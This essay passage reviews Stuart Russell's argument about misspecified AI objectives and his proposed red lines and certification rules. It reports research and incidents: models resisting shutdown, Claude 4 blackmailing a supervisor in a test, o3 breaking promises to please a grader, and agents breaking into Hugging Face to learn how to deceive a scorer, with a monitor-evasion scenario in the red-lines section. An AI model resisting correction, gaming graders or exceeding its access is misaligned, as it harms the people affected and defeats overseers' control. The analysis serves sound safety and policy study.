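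The two routes to self-preservation should lead to different behaviour. If a machine protects itself only to complete a task, it should stop protecting itself once the task is finished or its instructions rank shutdown above the task. An instinct copied from people should persist in both cases and grow stronger when the machine learns that somebody plans to delete it.

Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that this might reflect patterns in human data, such as the wish to protect others. Imitation explains that behaviour more easily than a drive to finish a task does, though the researchers also mentioned a general aversion to harming other agents. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about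 people than about language models. Both views allow for a model that acts out a story about survival, which would have real consequences if the model had access to real tools.

### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Even when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4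 resisted 2% of the time.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a stricter measure, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
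| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The two clearest sets of instructions, including the one that threatened replacement, also ended all resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 trials. The researchers concluded that the models had been unsure which of two instructions mattered more. They thought the original result pointed to accidents caused by unclear instructions and was little evidence that models pursue survival for its own sake.

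These results fit poorly with the claim Russell made in Delhi, since a survival instinct should have appeared when the model faced deletion. They fit his 2019 argument much better. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning was about completing the maths task or saving its progress, and Gemini stopped resisting once the task was done. A reader commented under the Google DeepMind post that a model may see that shutdown would prevent it from finishing and still give more weight to a clear instruction to allow shutdown. The reader doubted that developers could write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut, and Russell raised the same objection to LeCun's safeguards.

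Russell's argument covers the behaviour even if it was an accident, because Midas's wish was an accident of the same kind. However, the experiment shows that the objective was not fixed in the way the coffee robot's was, since one clear paragraph from a user was enough to change the model's priorities.

Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the maths task, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite an advance warning, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

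Thorstad also recounts an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. It could have done this because shutdown would interrupt whatever it was doing, or because it was imitating human writing, where blackmail to avert disaster is a familiar plot.

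### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, an automated grader often scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers want the model to learn the task, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

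*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that follows what it believes the grader rewards from one that follows what it believes its developer wants. The researchers took versions of o3 from several points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a coding job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

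| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it received any documents, so the first set did not teach it to deceive. It became honest when it learned from later documents that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leaders now preferred completion. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model had an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

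The researchers also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. Its choices between users and OpenAI's leaders changed comparatively little, which suggests it was becoming more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general. In an open model other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. The corresponding figures for a second open model were 15 and 2 points.

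This is the best experimental support for applying Russell's argument to language models. Reinforcement learning appears to push them back toward the standard model, with the grader's score as the objective. The evidence also illustrates his reply to Brooks that a machine can understand what people want without pursuing it. In one transcript, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure, concluded that the grader would want the job finished, and broke its promise.

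The trend was weaker, however, in two of the four main coding tests. These versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that the released model had, so the results show what reinforcement learning can do when nothing counteracts it. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit known flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined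 the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were built on an internal research model.

The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon found out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, hoping to find clues in Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, confirms that this was the most common reason agents gave for joining. The agents rarely aimed to deceive humans.

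OpenAI had not set up a scorer to read the records, so the check the agents expected did not exist. They could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The incident resembles what Russell describes in several ways. The score was a proxy for skill at a task, and when a task was impossible, the agents could raise their score only by cheating. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but carried it out anyway. They also sought login credentials, computing infrastructure and wider access, which are the kind of instrumental goals Omohundro predicted. They could have done all this without hostility to Hugging Face or a wish to survive.

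It is less clear that each agent was maximizing its own score. Some gathered information for the others by taking risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Many of these agents already expected to be disqualified and had little to lose, but others seemed inclined to help their peers. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so nobody can yet trace the break-in to a particular error in a training objective. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and warned that these agents had made mistakes.

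Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) presented the behaviour of such agents as confirming Russell's warnings. OpenAI lost control of the agents for several days. It had already paused some evaluations after an outage on July 4, fixed a weakness and erased the agents' earlier messages, but a new set of agents built another message board within about a day of the restart. People regained control of the attack on Hugging Face when the company cut off the agents' access on July 13, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model. METR quotes three agents that noticed they had lost access. Two decided to wait, and the third told the others that its credential no longer worked. The attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after July 13, beyond the period that METR examined.

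In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Calling it a major warning shot is easy to defend, but saying it might be the last is a forecast about how quickly agents will become harder to stop, which the incident alone cannot settle.

### Does alignment training carry over?

Developers try to counteract bad behaviour, with partial success. Russell told the Senate that training on human ratings had made ChatGPT less likely to make racist remarks or advise people on how to commit suicide, though such answers still occurred.

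A model's behavior is harder to control in situations unlike those in its training. Earlier research that Højmark and colleagues review found that training a model to cheat for reward can make it misbehave on unfamiliar prompts as well. Inoculation prompting partly prevents this by narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what the training rewards. However, the technique can still have unwanted effects in new situations.

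Good test results are also hard to interpret if a model responds to what it thinks the grader wants. The late version of o3 looked honest when it believed honesty earned reward. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports both sides. A leading company had trained a successor that was less safe in some respects than its previous model, as Russell would expect. But the company noticed and did not release it, the kind of testing and correction Pinker and LeCun expected of engineers.

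All of this evidence comes from systems that people could still correct afterwards. Twitter could change its ranking, researchers could rewrite the shutdown instructions, and OpenAI could deactivate one model and cancel another. The observations are therefore evidence about whether AI systems pursue the wrong things and sometimes obstruct correction, but they do not show whether a more capable system could keep resisting correction successfully. Nobody could safely test that directly, because people could not undo a bad result.

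## The 2023 Senate testimony and the call for red lines

On July 25, 2023, Russell testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, who had taken part in the Facebook debate, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had announced voluntary safety commitments at the White House. According to the official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, called these commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and wanted the hearing to lead to laws.

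### From control to the burden of proof

Russell gave the senators a short version of his argument about misspecified objectives, and added that nobody knows what objectives language models have. He did not simply ask for a ban on dangerous AI, for two reasons he acknowledged in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. Nobody knows how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity's existence, and nobody can give developers an approved design to follow, as regulators can for standard nuclear power plants. Russell hoped assistance games would one day provide such a design, but considered them far from ready.

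He therefore put the burden of proof on developers. Providers of aircraft and medicines have to show that their products meet stated safety criteria before selling them. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. Under this rule, a system whose safety is unknown cannot be sold until its developer shows that it is safe. If a regulator had to prove danger instead, the system would stay on sale in the meantime, and the proof may never come because even the developers cannot explain how their systems work internally.

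People can accept this rule without believing that loss of control is likely, if they think the possible harm is very large and hard to reverse. LeCun expected people to notice bad objectives and change them, so he would have less reason to accept it.

### What Russell asked Congress for

In his opening statement, Russell made four new proposals: a right to know when one is dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill, a kill switch, and the recall of systems that break the rules. He added others in his written testimony. Some of these proposals follow from his argument about objectives, while others address harms that could occur even if every machine did exactly what its user wanted.

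| Proposal | Connection with the argument about objectives |
|---|---|
| A shutdown mechanism that reaches every copy of a system, which the provider must activate if the system replicates itself or breaks into other computers | Direct: a machine may resist shutdown in order to achieve its objective |
| No self-replication | Direct: copies make a system harder to stop |
| No breaking into other computers | Direct: wider access helps with almost any objective |
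| Access for researchers to social media data | Direct: they could measure what engagement objectives do to users |
| A right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine | Partial: it limits manipulation by machines, but also fraud by people |
| No algorithms that can decide to kill people | Mostly separate: weapons |
| No help with biological or chemical weapons | Separate: misuse by people |
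| No defamation of real people, and no disclosure of secrets from training data | Separate: reputation, privacy and security |
| Labels on machine-generated content | Separate: disinformation |

Russell proposed that any system that broke the rules on behaviour be taken off the market immediately, with a possible fine for its provider. He also asked for licences for providers, a register of AI systems, a new federal agency and an international coordinating body.

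Russell treats defamation as seriously as self-replication because he thinks a rule against either would force developers to learn how to predict and control their systems. ChatGPT had falsely reported that an American law professor had been found guilty of sexual harassment. A company that cannot prevent such false statements has little basis for promising that a later model will never copy itself.

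None of these rules would stop somebody who ignored the law, so Russell also suggested changing the hardware. Computers now run any program they do not recognize as malicious, and he wants them to run only programs they can verify as safe. At first the computer might check for an authorized producer's digital signature, and later for a proof of safety attached to the program. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so a criminal group could not easily build its own machines to avoid the check. Russell admitted the change would be a huge undertaking.

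### How a red line works

That September, Fortune (2023) described Russell's proposals as a series of red lines for governments worldwide to set. A red line is a behaviour that no AI system may show. Russell gave his reason for this approach in Hong Kong in January 2025, as Gu (2025) reported in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*. He said general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for anybody to define safety easily, but people can list particular behaviours to rule out.

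Russell and eight colleagues developed the idea in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They separate limits on how people use AI from limits on what a system may do, even to satisfy a legitimate request. For example, an AI agent must not spy on somebody through a webcam, even if that would be useful to its user. Ideally, a red line is clear enough to measure, applies everywhere, and prohibits something most people would find obviously unacceptable. A developer also should not be able to satisfy it with a simple output filter.

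The model for this is nuclear regulation, which Russell explains in an essay, "Make AI safe or make safe AI?", reproduced with hostile comments in a critic's blog post, *Red Lines* (2025). Nuclear plant operators must calculate how combinations of faults could damage the reactor core and show that the expected time before this happens exceeds a legal minimum. The regulator can question the assumptions. If the calculation treats two tubes as failing independently, the regulator may ask whether the same company made both. At the Senate hearing, Russell recalled that the standard had risen from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million years.

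Suppose a government applied this method to computer break-ins and allowed at most one per million tasks. A developer runs its agents inside a software enclosure, with a monitor meant to stop any agent that gets out. The enclosure fails in one task out of 10,000, and the monitor misses one escape in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the break-in rate is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in 10 million tasks, and the developer may release the system. But the regulator notices that an agent outside the enclosure could switch off the monitor. In the worst case, the rate is then one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, and the system stays off the market until the developer fixes the design. If the system broke into a computer after release, the developer would have to shut it down and withdraw it, and could release it again only after showing that this would not happen again.

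Russell's own argument implies a weakness in the comparison with reactors. A capable agent with a reason to escape might search for a flaw that two safety devices share, which tubes do not do. Failure rates measured on agents that were not trying to escape would then be far too low.

### Vague lines and missing proofs

Some red lines are hard to define. Russell and his co-authors acknowledge that whether advice helps someone build a weapon depends on what they already know and intend, and that defamation law differs between countries. Self-replication and breaking into computers are easier to define, though the rule on break-ins has to allow for security firms that attack a client's computers with permission. Russell accepts in his essay that an automated detector may catch only some of the behaviour a reasonable person would object to. A human regulator could judge the rest.

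A more serious difficulty for Russell is that a list of prohibitions can be incomplete in the same way as an objective, a point he had made against LeCun's safeguards. A system could respect every red line and still prevent people from correcting it, perhaps by persuading its operators that it was working well. Russell answers that the rules are necessary but not sufficient for safety, and that much of their value lies in what developers would have to learn in order to comply.

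It is also unclear how developers could prove compliance. Amodei told the same hearing that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that developers could not easily find all of a system's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely. He warned that regulation would be a rubber stamp without good measurements. The critic in *Red Lines* adds that engineers built aircraft before anybody knew how to make them safe, and that a regulator would be unable to follow a long proof after a dozen pages.

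Russell told the senators that difficulty "is no excuse". He estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups working on general-purpose AI, more than any government agency could spend on safety. A company that had to withdraw its product until it could rule out another violation might go out of business, so it would have a strong incentive to understand or redesign its systems.

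How strict the rule would be depends on what counts as proof. Russell prefers mathematical guarantees. The World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the gold standard but allows other approaches, such as a structured argument backed by evidence. Statistical evidence, which regulators accept for medicines, is easier to produce but requires a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system breaks into computers less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million tasks without a break-in. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Russell concedes in his essay that the usual training on human feedback does not support high-confidence claims about behaviour, so a strict version of his rule would probably keep today's language models off the market.

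### Large companies and lost benefits

Another objection is that safety rules protect the companies already in the lead. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but objects to using them as a pretext for entrenching American AI companies. Rules can have this effect when compliance has a high fixed cost that only large companies can afford.

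Russell argued in 2023 that licensing need not be a heavy burden. A restaurant in the United States needs about ten permits to open, yet around 50,000 restaurants open every year. The comparison is reasonable for licences and registration, but a safety case for an advanced AI system would cost far more than a restaurant permit. However, his rules would also threaten large companies, since a single violation could take their main product off the market.

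Large companies might also gain influence over the regulator. The critic in *Red Lines* cites the Boeing 737 MAX and says the short-staffed US aviation authority may appoint a planemaker's own employee as its inspector. Blumenthal raised the same worry about an AI agency. He proposed letting people sue companies directly, and the witnesses nodded.

Companies also warn that strict rules would deprive society of the benefits of AI. Fortune quotes Google as supporting regulation that reduces risks "while still enabling innovation". Russell told the Senate that there is "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", because a system that harms people is not good AI. But certification would also delay systems that later turned out to be safe. Russell values general-purpose AI at $14 quadrillion or more, so a delay could be very expensive. He makes a better argument in his written testimony,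 that it is better to prepare early and have time to spare than to prepare too late. Here he accepts that delay may be a real loss and claims that the loss is worth accepting.

### From the Senate forum to mandatory certification

In December 2023 Russell contributed to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) focuses on the burden of proof and asks for proofs that systems will not cross certain "red lines", including self-replication and the disclosure of classified information. Violations would lead to immediate termination. Every copy of an open-source system would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. This would be hard to enforce because people who can modify a program can try to remove such code.

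Russell's Berkeley center helped organize the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 statement urging governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The statement did not specify the red lines, and Segerie, another organizer, replied to a critic that the next step was to push for concrete ones. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) described a closed session in which 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which risks to rule out and whether governments could enforce the rules.

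By 2026 Russell was putting more emphasis on competition between companies. As Bove reported, he told AFP in February that the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. He also told NDTV that one chief executive considered a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would make governments regulate. Nobody can check these private conversations, but the problem Russell describes is familiar in economics. A rule that binds all the companies lets each one wait without falling behind the others.

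In September 2026 Amodei publicly proposed slowing down, with support from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. He compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the drivers without stopping the race. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, leading companies in democratic countries would share standards, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

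Russell rejected the comparison, according to InternetUA's account of a Guardian article. He said a new aircraft enters service when it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if this takes more than a year. He compared the alternative to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping to finish the tests in time. On a closer reading, however, he found some agreement with Amodei.

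Russell is right that a slower schedule does not guarantee a safe system. But certification before release does not cover the harm a model can do while its developer is still training or testing it. Amodei's more detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), goes further than such certification in that it would let governments block risky training.

### The rules in force in December 2026

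No US federal law requires AI developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any licensing requirement. In practice the government has gone further, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. This shows that a government can take a model off the market quickly, but Russell wants recalls to follow from published rules that give the developer a clear way to earn the right to return.

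The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, is also voluntary. Under it, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). This partly meets Russell's call for third-party testing, though the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

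The European Union has come closer to what Russell proposed. Article 50 of its AI Act gives people the right to know when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). These powers resemble the recall he proposed, but providers of general-purpose models do not need a certificate before release, so the burden of proof is lighter than he wants.

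The Commission may soon test the limits of these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests beyond the law's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Russell's ban on break-ins would not cover such tests either if it applied only to systems on the market.

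His proposed ban on algorithms that can decide to kill is at an earlier stage. Governments agreed in Geneva on November 21 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to write the rules.
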